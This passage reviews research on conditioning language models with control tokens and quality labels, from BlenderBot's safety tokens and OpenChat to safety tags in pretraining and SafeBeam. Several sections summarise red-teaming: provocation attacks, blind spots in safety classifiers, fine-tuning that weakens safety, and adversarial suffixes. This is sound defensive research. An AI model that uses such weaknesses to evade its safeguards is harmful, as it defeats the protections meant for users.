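Control labels can come from a word list instead of a classifier. In *Queens are Powerful too* (2019), Dinan and colleagues sorted responses into four bins by whether they contained any words from a list of female words and any from a list of male words. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues used these bins to fine-tune Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chat model, BlenderBot. On ordinary conversations, 4.3% of the original model's responses contained male words and 4.1% contained female words. Requesting neither kind reduced these shares to 0.8% and 1.6%, while requesting only female words produced them in 68% of responses. The neutral request also cut the share of replies to Reddit conversations that a toxicity classifier flagged from 10.0%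 to 5.3%, but it did not help when people deliberately provoked the model.

Datasets of informative conversation mix sourced facts with personal opinions and anecdotes. To address this problem, Rashkin and colleagues, in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021), scored each response with several automatic measures related to its faithfulness to a supplied piece of evidence. They turned the scores into control tokens and fine-tuned the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5 with these tokens before the input. Readers found the output more faithful and more objective when the models were given the tokens for faithful responses. Faithfulness is a relationship between the response and the input, which is what See and colleagues' network could not learn. That failure was therefore probably due to the small model or the particular measure of similarity,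 not to conditional training itself.

### Safe and unsafe tokens

Xu and colleagues applied the same method to offensive language. They used a classifier to label each response in the training data as safe or unsafe, then appended a Safe or Unsafe token to the conversation preceding that response. At inference they always used the Safe token.

They first trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit conversations. A toxicity classifier flagged 16.1% of replies from a model without control tokens, 6.1% of replies generated with the Safe token and 74.4% of those generated with the Unsafe token. Requesting the style "calm" gave a lower rate than the Safe token, 3.8%.

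They also trained a model of the same size after deleting every example that their safety classifier flagged, which removed 30% of the data. That model's rate was 5.8%, against 15.9% for the model trained on everything. On this measure, labelling the bad examples worked about as well as deleting them, but the model trained with labels can still produce offensive replies if someone requests them.

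Xu and colleagues got a weaker result when they fine-tuned the full BlenderBot with the tokens instead of training from scratch. The rate of flagged replies fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%, perhaps because the model saw much less labelled text during fine-tuning.

They compared the tokens with two other uses of a safety classifier. One is an output filter, which checks the user's message and the model's reply and replaces the reply with a change of subject if it flags either. The other makes the replacement in the training data, so the model learns to change the subject itself and needs no classifier at inference.

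Human judges rated replies to 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model. Other raters compared pairs of ordinary conversations and chose the partner they would prefer for a long conversation.

| Version of BlenderBot | Flagged replies to Reddit conversations | Acceptable replies to provocation | Preferred to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10.0% | 55.0% | – |
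| Safe token | 8.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Trained to change the subject | 0.9% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Output filter | not tested | 87.2% | 45% |
| Output filter retrained on provocations | not tested | 94.4% | 47% |

None of the preferences in the last column differs significantly from 50%, so the safer versions were about as engaging as the original. A version that gave a fixed apology instead of changing the subject was preferred only 40% of the time, which is significantly below 50%. The model that learned to change the subject did so in 66% of its replies to Reddit conversations, which partly explains its low rate of flagged replies. On a politer dataset, it changed the subject in only 0.2% of its replies.

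Xu and colleagues had people rate two of the style tokens in the smaller model, but not the Safe token. Raters found 62% of the model's replies to provocation acceptable when no style was requested, 60% when the request was for "calm" and 21% when it was for "hostile". The calm token had reduced flagged replies to ordinary Reddit conversations by three quarters, but it did not stop the model from going along with a user who was trying to provoke it. Xu and colleagues called their results on control tokens inconclusive and recommended the retrained filter.

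### Blind spots in classifier labels

A Safe token means only that a classifier did not flag the response. If the classifier always misses some kind of offensive response, requesting Safe makes those responses more likely by the same factor as harmless ones. More training on the same labels cannot correct this, because even a model that fit the labels perfectly would behave this way.

Xu and colleagues measured the size of such blind spots using F1, which combines the share of unsafe messages that a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Their main classifier scored between 80 and 91 on three established test sets made up largely of single messages written by people. It scored 61 on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Adding such conversations to the training data raised that score to 81.

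Human raters judged 45% of the original BlenderBot's replies to the provocations unacceptable. Filtering with the first classifier left 12.8% unacceptable, more than a quarter of the original rate. The retrained classifier reduced the figure to 5.6% without any change to the chat model. A Safe token based on the first classifier's labels would have been attached to the kinds of unacceptable reply that the classifier missed.

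Even the retrained classifier missed some cases. In one, the chatbot was asked for its least favorite country and replied that it lived in the US and hated it there. No word in the reply is offensive. The gender bins have a similar limit, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because a fixed list of words cannot detect bias expressed in other words.

Classifiers also label some harmless text as Unsafe. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that features of African American English correlate with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. If a classifier learns this correlation and mislabels harmless sentences in the dialect, a model trained on its labels will avoid the dialect as well as insults when asked for a Safe response.

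An output filter misses the same cases, but the developer can replace it in an afternoon, whereas replacing a label requires relabelling the data and retraining the model.

### From tokens to prompts and settings

Chat models that follow instructions have made most of these tokens unnecessary, because a developer can describe the desired style in the system prompt and change it at any time.

Projects that generate artificial dialogues show the change from fine-tuning to prompting. *TOAD* (2024) gave a language model a short definition and some examples of each style to produce six versions of the assistant's replies, at low, medium and high verbosity, each with and without imitation of the user's way of speaking. *ConVAWG* (2026), which simulates abusive online conversations, retrieves written style notes on the speaker's character, the stage of escalation and the type of crime, and adds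 them to the prompt. Smith and colleagues would have needed a classifier and a new round of fine-tuning for each new set of styles.

Some settings of current models still look like control tokens because they have a few fixed values. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a reasoning effort setting and GPT-5 has a verbosity setting, both with the values low, medium and high. A developer could train such a setting by labelling existing responses by length, which would be conditional training. Reinforcement learning could produce the same behavior by rewarding responses that fit the requested level. Without better documentation of how these settings were trained, their success is not evidence for either method.

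A disadvantage of prompts is that instructions and ordinary text reach the model through the same input. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with source labels like those in CTRL. A model without a label has to infer the source $c$ from the text so far:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\sum_c p(y_t\mid y_{<t},c)\,p(c\mid y_{<t})$$

Whoever writes the context therefore controls $p(c\mid y_{<t})$. For example, a few sentences that resemble a Reddit thread can make the model continue the text as one. If the label $c$ is an input, the model uses $p(y_t\mid y_{<t},c)$ and does not have to infer $c$ from the context.

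Castillo and colleagues put the label in a separate part of the network, which the text-generating part can read but not change. Their 3-billion-parameter model selects from 844 semantic features that describe the upcoming passage, and it was trained with them from the start of pretraining. They report that it was about as steerable as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, and much more resistant to adversarial prompts. They have not tested the design at the scale of current commercial models, which get much more training in following instructions.

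## Source and quality labels for learning from mixed-quality data

The labels in the dialogue experiments gave the user a choice, but labels may also help a model learn from data of mixed quality when the developer always wants the best available answer. A typical dataset for a chat model contains a few thousand answers from an expert or a strong model and many more from a weaker source. The developer can train on the good answers alone, train on everything without labels, or label each answer and always request the best label when using the model.

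With unlimited data, filtering and labelling give the same result, because a model trained only on the answers with label $c$ also learns $p(y\mid x,c)$. Any difference between them comes from the limits of real data and networks. The labelled model can share what it learns across labels, as Ficler and Goldberg's did, but it can also pick up mistakes from the mediocre answers if the network does not fully separate the labels.

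### C-RLFT and OpenChat

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ShareGPT, a collection of about 70,000 conversations that people had held with OpenAI's models and then shared. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Nobody had graded the answers, so the only label was the name of the model. To check that this label was related to quality, they had GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each model, and GPT-4's scored higher overall.

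They call their method conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning (C-RLFT), although the model never samples a response during training. It has four steps.

1. Write the source into the conversation. The speakers are "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant" in one group and "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant" in the other.
2. Give every GPT-4 conversation a reward of 1 and every GPT-3.5 conversation the same lower reward, $\alpha$.
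3. Train with the next-token loss, giving more weight to the group with the higher reward.
4. At inference, always use the GPT-4 speaker names.

The weights come from the KL-regularized objective, with one change. In place of the pretrained model, the reference is $\pi_c$, the distribution of responses in the dataset for a given prompt and label. The optimum is then the exponential tilt of $\pi_c$, proportional to $\pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}$, and the training loss is

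$$L=-\sum_{(x,y,c)} w_c\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c),\qquad w_c=e^{r_c/\beta}$$

The reward $r_c$ depends only on the label, so the factor $e^{r_c/\beta}$ is the same for every response with that label and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The optimum is therefore $\pi_c$, the target of plain conditional training. The weights affect only how closely a network with limited capacity fits each of the two groups. Wang, Cheng and colleagues set them to 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5 conversations. The 6,000 GPT-4 conversations then have a total weight of 6,000 and the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations 6,400, which raises GPT-4's share of the training weight from 9% to 48%.

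They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B in this way and had language models judge its answers against those of older OpenAI models on three sets of questions. The fine-tuned model won 77.3% of comparisons on average, compared with 74.4% for Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained from the same base model with SFT and RLHF. The table gives the win rates for versions trained without the label, the weights or part of the data.

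| Training data | Label | Weights | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | yes | yes | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| All | yes | no | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| All | no | yes | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| All | no | no | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 only | no | no | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5 only | no | no | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

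The published average for the GPT-4-only model is 64.5, but its three scores average 67.9, so one of the four numbers is probably a misprint.

The label accounts for most of the improvement. The label alone raises the average by 21 points, while the weights alone raise it by 8, and by only 3 when the label is already in use. This makes sense because a model without labels has to produce one blend of the two sources, and weights can only change the proportions. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues gave the trained model the GPT-3.5 speaker names at inference, its scores fell substantially, so it had learned to tell the sources apart.

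Filtering, which trains on GPT-4's conversations alone, is the harder baseline to beat. The full method beats it by about 9 points, but nearly all of that comes from MT-bench, where the difference is 24 points. The two are level on Vicuna-bench. The label without weights scores 4 points below filtering there, but Vicuna-bench has only 80 questions, so a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. MT-bench asks a follow-up to every question and includes mathematics and programming, so 6,000 conversations may have been enough to teach GPT-4's style but not to cover those tasks. Judges related to GPT-4 may favor text that resembles GPT-4's, but that would also help the filtered model.

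The good examples, from GPT-4, were still worth much more than the mediocre ones, from GPT-3.5. Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed up to 40% of the conversations from one source at a time, which is about 2,400 for GPT-4 and 25,600 for GPT-3.5. Scores fell only modestly in either case, but they fell more without the GPT-4 conversations, even though far fewer were removed.

### Correct and incorrect programs

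Developers can label programs by correctness, a more direct measure of quality than source, because tests show whether a program works. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests that used this label. The fine-tuning data contained an average of more than 900 human submissions for each of 13,328 problems, and about 36% were correct. The developers added a line to each problem description stating whether the submission that followed was correct. When generating programs, they always set this line to "CORRECT SOLUTION".

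To test the effect of the label, a model with 1.1 billion parameters wrote many programs for each problem. The system discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem description and submitted at most ten of the rest. With 1,000 programs per problem, the label raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6%. If the solve rate grows with the logarithm of the number of programs, a model without the label would have needed about 3,500 programs to do as well. With a million programs, the share rose only from 22.4% to 23.2%, which is within the margin of error. The gain was probably smaller because the label makes correct programs more common, which matters less when the system can search through a million programs for the rare correct ones.

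These numbers do not measure the effect of the label alone, because the developers introduced it together with a second training task, in which a small added network predicted whether the submission was correct. They also did not report a version in which the only change was deleting the incorrect submissions, so the gain over filtering is unknown.

In AlphaCode's training data, the problem descriptions also included a difficulty rating and topic tags, which contestants cannot see during a contest. At inference, the developers set these labels to random values. This makes the model's attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to succeed. The model solved 13.5% of problems with a new random set of tags for each program, about the same as with the true tags (13.3%), but 11.9% when all the programs for a problem shared one random set.

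### Failed attempts by agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, compared labelling failed attempts with discarding them. They had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 school mathematics questions three times each, with a calculator as a tool, which produced roughly 9,000 successful trajectories (full records of reasoning, tool calls and results) and 12,000 failed ones. They appended a sentence to each question asking for a solution that "correctly" or "incorrectly" answers it, depending on whether the attempt had succeeded. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on these trajectories, computing the loss only on text the agent had written. At inference, they always asked for a correct solution.

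The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics questions. The last two columns are for models that also trained on 10,000 failed trajectories.

| Model | Successful trajectories | Failures discarded | Failures unlabelled | Failures labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
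| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Labelling the failures beat discarding them in every row, but the gain ranged from 8.7 points in the first row to 0.5 in the last. Most of the first-row gain came from adding the failures, which gave 7.5 points even without labels. The labels added between 1.2 and 2.5 points in every row. They mattered most in the last row, where adding the failures lowered performance by 1.7 points without labels and raised it by 0.5 with them.

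Part of the first-row gain may also come from longer training. All models trained for two passes over their data in batches of 64, which is about 62 updates for 2,000 trajectories and 375 for 12,000. A model may not have finished learning the format after only 62 updates. This is less of a concern in a smaller experiment on step-by-step reasoning without tools, which added 1,600 failures to 2,000 successes and so less than doubled the number of updates. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 58.5% without labels and to 59.4% with them.

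Wang, Li and colleagues also measured how well labelling the failures kept their mistakes out of the model's output. About 4% of tool calls in the successful trajectories were faulty, compared with 15% in the mixture of successes and failures. The 7B model made faulty calls 3.6% of the time when trained only on successes, 10.5% when unlabelled failures were added, and 7.9% when the failures were labelled. Perfect conditioning would have kept the rate near 4%. The label removed about a third of the extra errors, but the model trained with labels still answered more questions correctly, probably because better reasoning outweighed the remaining tool errors.

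The wording of the label barely affected accuracy, which was 63.6% with "correct" and "incorrect", 63.3% with the two words swapped, and 64.0% with two random strings. After thousands of examples, the model's existing associations with the words hardly seem to matter, as long as the labels distinguish the groups.

### When labelling beats filtering

Bad examples are most useful when they cover something that the good ones leave out. Filtering by success removes the hardest questions, which have no successful attempt. In the mathematics data, GPT-3.5 failed all three attempts on about 2,000 of the 7,000 questions. Each extra attempt solved fewer new questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, a later version of the same work, report successes on 3,233 questions after one attempt, 4,577 after two and 5,100 after three. For the remaining questions, a failed trajectory is the only example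 of how to read the problem and set up a calculation.

The benefit shrinks as good examples become plentiful. The four rows of the agent table show this, as does a test of perplexity on unseen successful trajectories. Perplexity fell as Wang, Li and colleagues added failures to 2,000 successes, then levelled off well above that of a model trained on 4,000 successes. By this measure, even 12,000 failures helped less than 2,000 more successes. However, the relative value of negative and positive examples depends on the task and the method. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during one critical phase of training, an added negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an added positive one.

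The failures also have to be good enough to learn from. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the labelled model did worse than one trained on successes alone, by 3.2 points with 2,000 successes and 6.2 points with 5,000. Extra updates alone therefore do not explain the gains from GPT-3.5's failures. Because the same parameters serve both labels, a developer cannot rely on the label to neutralize bad data, even though in theory examples labelled "incorrect" have no effect on a request for "correct". Wang, Han and colleagues found no measure that distinguishes useful failures from harmful ones in advance.

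A noisy label weakens both filtering and labelling, because both target $p(y\mid x,c)$. In practice, a small subset is easier to check by hand. A developer with 70,000 conversations may be able to have people check the best 6,000, and training on that clean subset may beat training on all 70,000 with an automatic label. The developer could also train on all the conversations, giving the checked subset the top label and the rest a lower one. Good answers given the lower label would not distort the target distribution for the top label.

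Finer labels can recover some of the information that a binary label discards. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Wang, Li and colleagues split the failures into two groups by how much of the correct answer they contained. The 7B model answered 27.4% of questions exactly when trained without failures, 28.8% with one failure label and 29.8% with two. With only 500 successes, accuracy with one failure label peaked at 500 failures and declined at 1,000, while accuracy with two was still rising at 1,000. These gains are small, but they are consistent with the model learning different things from almost-right and hopeless attempts.

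### Reasoning traces of mixed correctness

Since 2025 the question has come up again with reasoning traces, the long working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers can check the answer automatically and usually discard traces that end in a wrong one, but several recent results suggest that these traces can be useful for training. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved after training on model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers, and often did better than after training on correct traces written by people. The paper's explanation is that model-written text is easier to learn because it is closer to what the student model would write itself, and that a wrong trace often contains many correct steps.

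*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports the second reason. Two 32-billion-parameter language models graded samples of 10,000 wrong traces from each dataset and judged that most had correct or mostly correct intermediate steps. But the wrong traces had no special advantage here, since training with more unique correct traces gave an average score of 43.4 on general reasoning tasks, compared with 43.7 for the original mixture. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports a larger difference for Qwen2.5-14B. Training on correct mathematics traces improved mathematics but transferred weakly to other subjects, while training on wrong ones brought broader gains.

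Training on wrong traces helped these models even without a label marking the traces as wrong. Much of what a model learns from a trace is therefore common to right and wrong attempts, which is the condition under which labelling should beat filtering. It also means that a label for the final answer describes the trace poorly, since the reasoning can be sound when the answer is wrong, or faulty when the answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) corrupts the reasoning and the answer, separately or together, in different proportions of the training data.

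Several methods therefore mark the mistake itself instead of the whole response. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), a training example can contain a wrong first answer, a critique and a revision. The wrong answer stays in the context, but the loss skips its tokens, so the model learns to correct the mistake without learning to write it. *LogicTrack* (2026) finds wrong steps with a formal logic solver and follows each with a special backtracking token and a verified continuation. About 6,000 such examples teach the model to write the token itself after a wrong step, whereas a control token is given to the model before the text it labels. *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, by Kruengkrai and Yoshino, assigns a return of zero to each failed action an agent takes in a text environment, so that the sound actions around it can still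 count as good examples.

### Current practice

Labelling has not displaced filtering in published training recipes. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models whose developers removed a substantial portion of the original SFT data and kept only the chosen response from preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines filtering with repetition in pretraining. In one example, the developers discard the lowest-rated 40% of the text and repeat the top 5% seven times. Repetition works like the weights in OpenChat's experiment, which had much less effect than the label, but that result comes from one 13-billion-parameter chat model and may not apply to pretraining.

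Developers who use quality labels often do so because the weaker data contain something they cannot get elsewhere. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes an image generator that learns about the world from ordinary pictures and polish from attractive ones, with a prompt that distinguishes the two. For language models, *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that conditioning on quality feedback improves scaling at every stage of training. Its developers raised the share of one mathematics source in the data from 5.5% to 11.7% and cut high-quality web text from 21.5% to 7.5%, because they judged that quality labels give a clearer signal for mathematics, code and science than for general text.

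## Labels applied from pretraining onward

Most of the models described so far were first trained with labels in fine-tuning, after they had already learned in pretraining to write undesired text without any label. This order may matter in practice, although in theory it makes no difference because the target for a label, $p(y\mid x,c)$, is the same at either stage. A fine-tuning set is tiny next to the pretraining data, so the network may learn only a weak link between the label and what it learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, the Safe token of Xu and colleagues worked much better in a model trained with it from scratch than in the fine-tuned BlenderBot.

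### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with labels from the first token. The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. Each of the three tasks had an automatic scorer. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, a detector counted pieces of personal information such as names and phone numbers, and a style checker counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide.

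"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" put a control token, good or bad, before every sentence of text or line of code, which worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. Segments that scored above a threshold got the bad token. For personal information and code style, a single detection was enough. For toxicity, the threshold was a probability of only 0.00056, so many harmless sentences were probably labelled bad.

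To generate text, the researchers started with the good token. The training loss also covers the control tokens, so the model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. After a rude sentence, it could therefore write the bad token and continue in the same tone. To prevent this, the researchers set the probability of both tokens to zero during sampling. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write the good token before each line, and then deleted the good tokens from the output.

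The table compares conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional training | Keeps it after a bad token | Best or near-best scores on all tasks, with little loss of capability |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Best on code style, but a large loss of capability on two tasks |
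| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of each token in it | Good on toxicity, weak on the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies its loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward | Little improvement |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, with the reward measured against a predicted value | Little improvement |

Samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. These scores came from the same classifier that supplied the labels, so they don't reflect toxic text that it misses.

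Reward-weighted regression did poorly because the model still learned to imitate toxic sentences, with no label to distinguish them from harmless ones. In the toxicity task, $R$ is minus the probability of toxicity and $\beta$ was 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one.

Korbak and colleagues measured capability by estimating the KL divergence between each model and a much larger one, either GPT-3 or its coding counterpart Codex, and by running standard benchmarks. The conditional model was slightly better than the ordinarily pretrained model at predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, it came closer to ordinary pretraining than the other methods did. It did worse than ordinary pretraining on programming problems, where only filtering matched ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts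 at each problem.

They then had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output, over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering resisted these prompts best overall, and on toxicity and personal information the conditional model scored up to ten times lower than the ordinary model. But scores were still rising after the tenth round for every method, so a more persistent attacker would have provoked worse output.

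### Pretraining with labels against fine-tuning with labels

In the same paper, Korbak and colleagues tested whether it matters when labels are introduced. They took ordinary models halfway or nine tenths of the way through pretraining and switched to labelled data for the rest. Labels from the start gave better scores in every case. On personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. They describe the advantage over labelling only the last tenth as two- to threefold, although the printed scores give a factor of 1.8. The difference was larger under attack, where the model with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

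They interpret this to mean that learning bad behavior and then unlearning it works less well than never learning it as a default. The experiment supports this only in part, because the model with labels throughout also saw two to ten times as much labelled text. Adding new control tokens to an already trained model also made both its scores and its capability worse for about the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. On the other hand, real fine-tuning usually uses far less than a tenth of the training budget, so the practical gap could be wider than the one they measured.

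Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a large language model released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers document their training data, found that the description lacked the detail needed to reproduce the method. Google named the toxicity classifier but did not give the threshold or the unit of text that the classifier scored. PaLM 2 is therefore evidence that a major developer found the method worth using, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works at that scale.

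### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a label that nobody requests during generation. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" only into passages of web text that a classifier judged unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage's length.

A well-trained model should therefore predict the tag with a probability of about 0.05 times the chance that the current text is unsafe. If the text so far is 80% likely to be unsafe, the tag has a probability of 4%, and if it is 2% likely, 0.1%. The tag's probability thus acts as a safety classifier inside the model. SafeBeam uses it to choose between continuations. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial responses at once, extends each of them, and retains the most probable. SafeBeam adds a check at every token:

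1. Extend each partial response with its likeliest next tokens.
2. For each extended response, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. Keep the most probable of the rest and repeat.

SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, so it ranks them against each other and has no fixed standard of safety. If every candidate is harmful, it picks one of the less harmful ones. It also needs an extra prediction for each candidate at each step, which slows generation.

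Maini and colleagues combined the tags with three kinds of synthetic data: harmful text rewritten with explanations, refusals of harmful requests, and moral education. They then instruction-tuned all their models on data that included safety examples, and attacks seldom worked on any of them afterward. The models differed after further fine-tuning on school mathematics questions, which are harmless but still weaken safety training. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, measured as the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

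| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest web text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Filtering did well in the 2023 experiments, but those measured whether a model wrote toxic text, not whether it recognized a harmful request, so the two findings are compatible.

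They also compared a rate of about 8% for tags in pretraining with about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and had tags only in instruction tuning. That comparison probably exaggerates how much the timing of the tags matters. If standard pretraining means raw web text, the 30% model also lacked the synthetic data, which alone had lowered the rate to 20%. A fairer reading is that tags in pretraining cut the rate from 20% to 8%, while tags in fine-tuning cut it from about 39% to 30%. The first reduction is still larger, especially in relative terms.

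*Beyond Safe Data* replaces the tag with short written reflections on the safety of the preceding text, inserted at regular intervals during pretraining. It reports that models of the same size became better at classifying unsafe text and substantially harder to attack through prompts or fine-tuning.

### When to introduce the tags

Adding the tags from the first token is not always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the setup with 600 billion training tokens. Training began with safe text only, and the tags and synthetic data were introduced after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate. The last row covers attacks that add an optimized string of tokens to the request.

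| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Optimized attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends directly on the tag, so it makes sense that it usually works best when the model has had the most practice predicting tags. Sam and colleagues also found that a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe text most accurately when it used the activations of the model that had seen tags from the start. With SafeBeam, early tags made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often, but the answers it did give were more helpful.

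The evidence for starting early is strong only when the alternative is never starting. After pretraining, the model trained on safe text alone was the least safe. The choice between starting at 0%, 20% and 60% is less certain, because the error bars cover repeated sampling from a model, not repeated pretraining. Timing is also confounded with quantity, since a model that starts at 60% has only 240 billion tokens left to see the new data.

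### What a source label saves the model from inferring

Labels in pretraining can also record where a text came from, as in CTRL. MeCo, which Gao and colleagues published in 2025, also conditions on such metadata. According to Castillo and colleagues, MeCo makes training more efficient and lets users steer the model at inference, including away from harmful text. They add that Fan and colleagues have since studied how the metadata's type, level of detail and position affect learning.

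The label saves the model from having to infer the source, and information theory limits how much that can be worth. On average, knowing $c$ can reduce the loss on a whole document by at most the entropy of the label:

$$H(c)=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

This is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for two equally common sources, regardless of the document's length. For a million equally common websites, it is 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token in a 1,000-token document. Most of the saving comes at the beginning of the document, because the kind of source is usually clear after a few sentences.

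Metadata conditioning can hurt a model's predictions when the label is missing. Suppose a short prompt fits two sources equally well, and the correct next word has probability 0.5 in one and 0.01 in the other. A model that had learned to infer sources would average the two and give the word a probability of 0.255, for a loss of 1.37. A model that had always been told the source would have had no practice at inferring it, and if it predicted the word as though the text came from the wrong source, its loss would be 4.6. A long prompt makes the source clear and removes most of the difference, so metadata conditioning should do the most harm on short, ambiguous prompts without a label.

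One remedy is to leave some of the training text unlabelled. Korbak and colleagues omitted the control token from a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved their measure of capability and had a negligible effect on the misalignment scores.

### Labels extracted from the upcoming text

MANCELLE-3B, which Castillo and colleagues built with a separate input for the label, predicts its own labels when nobody supplies them. Its labels are far more detailed than "good" or a web address. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable topic or style.

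To label the training data, documents were cut into segments of about 256 tokens, and each segment was run separately through Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and its autoencoder. Of the autoencoder's 65,536 features, 16,261 were kept, with another language model judging their quality, and grouped into the 844 that MANCELLE uses. Each segment's label lists some of the features that are active in it and some that are not. A separate encoder, which the text cannot change, processes this list.

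A model learns nothing from a label it can already infer from the preceding text, as the source labels show. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced pieces of documents together, so that the earlier text predicted the next segment poorly and the model had to rely on the label. They also trained the model to predict the features of the next segment. At inference, the model uses these predictions as its label, and a user can steer it by mixing in the features of a desired concept, derived from examples or a one-sentence description.

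For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, on the same steered conversations. One version received the features and their levels as a list in the prompt, as in SteerLM, and another received a plain instruction. A language model judged how strongly the wanted concept appeared in each reply. Attackers then tried to remove the concept by adding a suffix to the user's message. The suffixes were proposed by a language model, written by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, or made of a few artificial tokens optimized by gradient descent.

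| Model and control | Concept score kept, proposed suffixes | Steered concepts broken, trained attacker | Concept score kept, optimized tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANCELLE-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| MANCELLE-3B, features from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style labels | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, plain instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |

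Before any attack, MANCELLE expressed the concept more strongly than the model with SteerLM-style labels, but less strongly than the model given a plain instruction, so its advantage is mainly robustness. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had far more training, kept only 26% of its concept score against the proposed suffixes when steered by an instruction in its prompt.

These results do not show that pretraining is the cause, because MANCELLE differs from the SteerLM-style model both in when the labels were introduced and in where they enter the network. All three attacks add to the text, and in the SteerLM-style model the label is part of that text, so an attacker can add text that competes with it. A smaller experiment removed other differences by comparing a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE with an ordinary model of nearly the same size and training data. After the attacks, concept scores were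 between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for MANCELLE and at most 0.83 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model also lacked a separate channel, so this experiment does not separate the two explanations either. A model pretrained with the same labels in its ordinary text input would help to do so.

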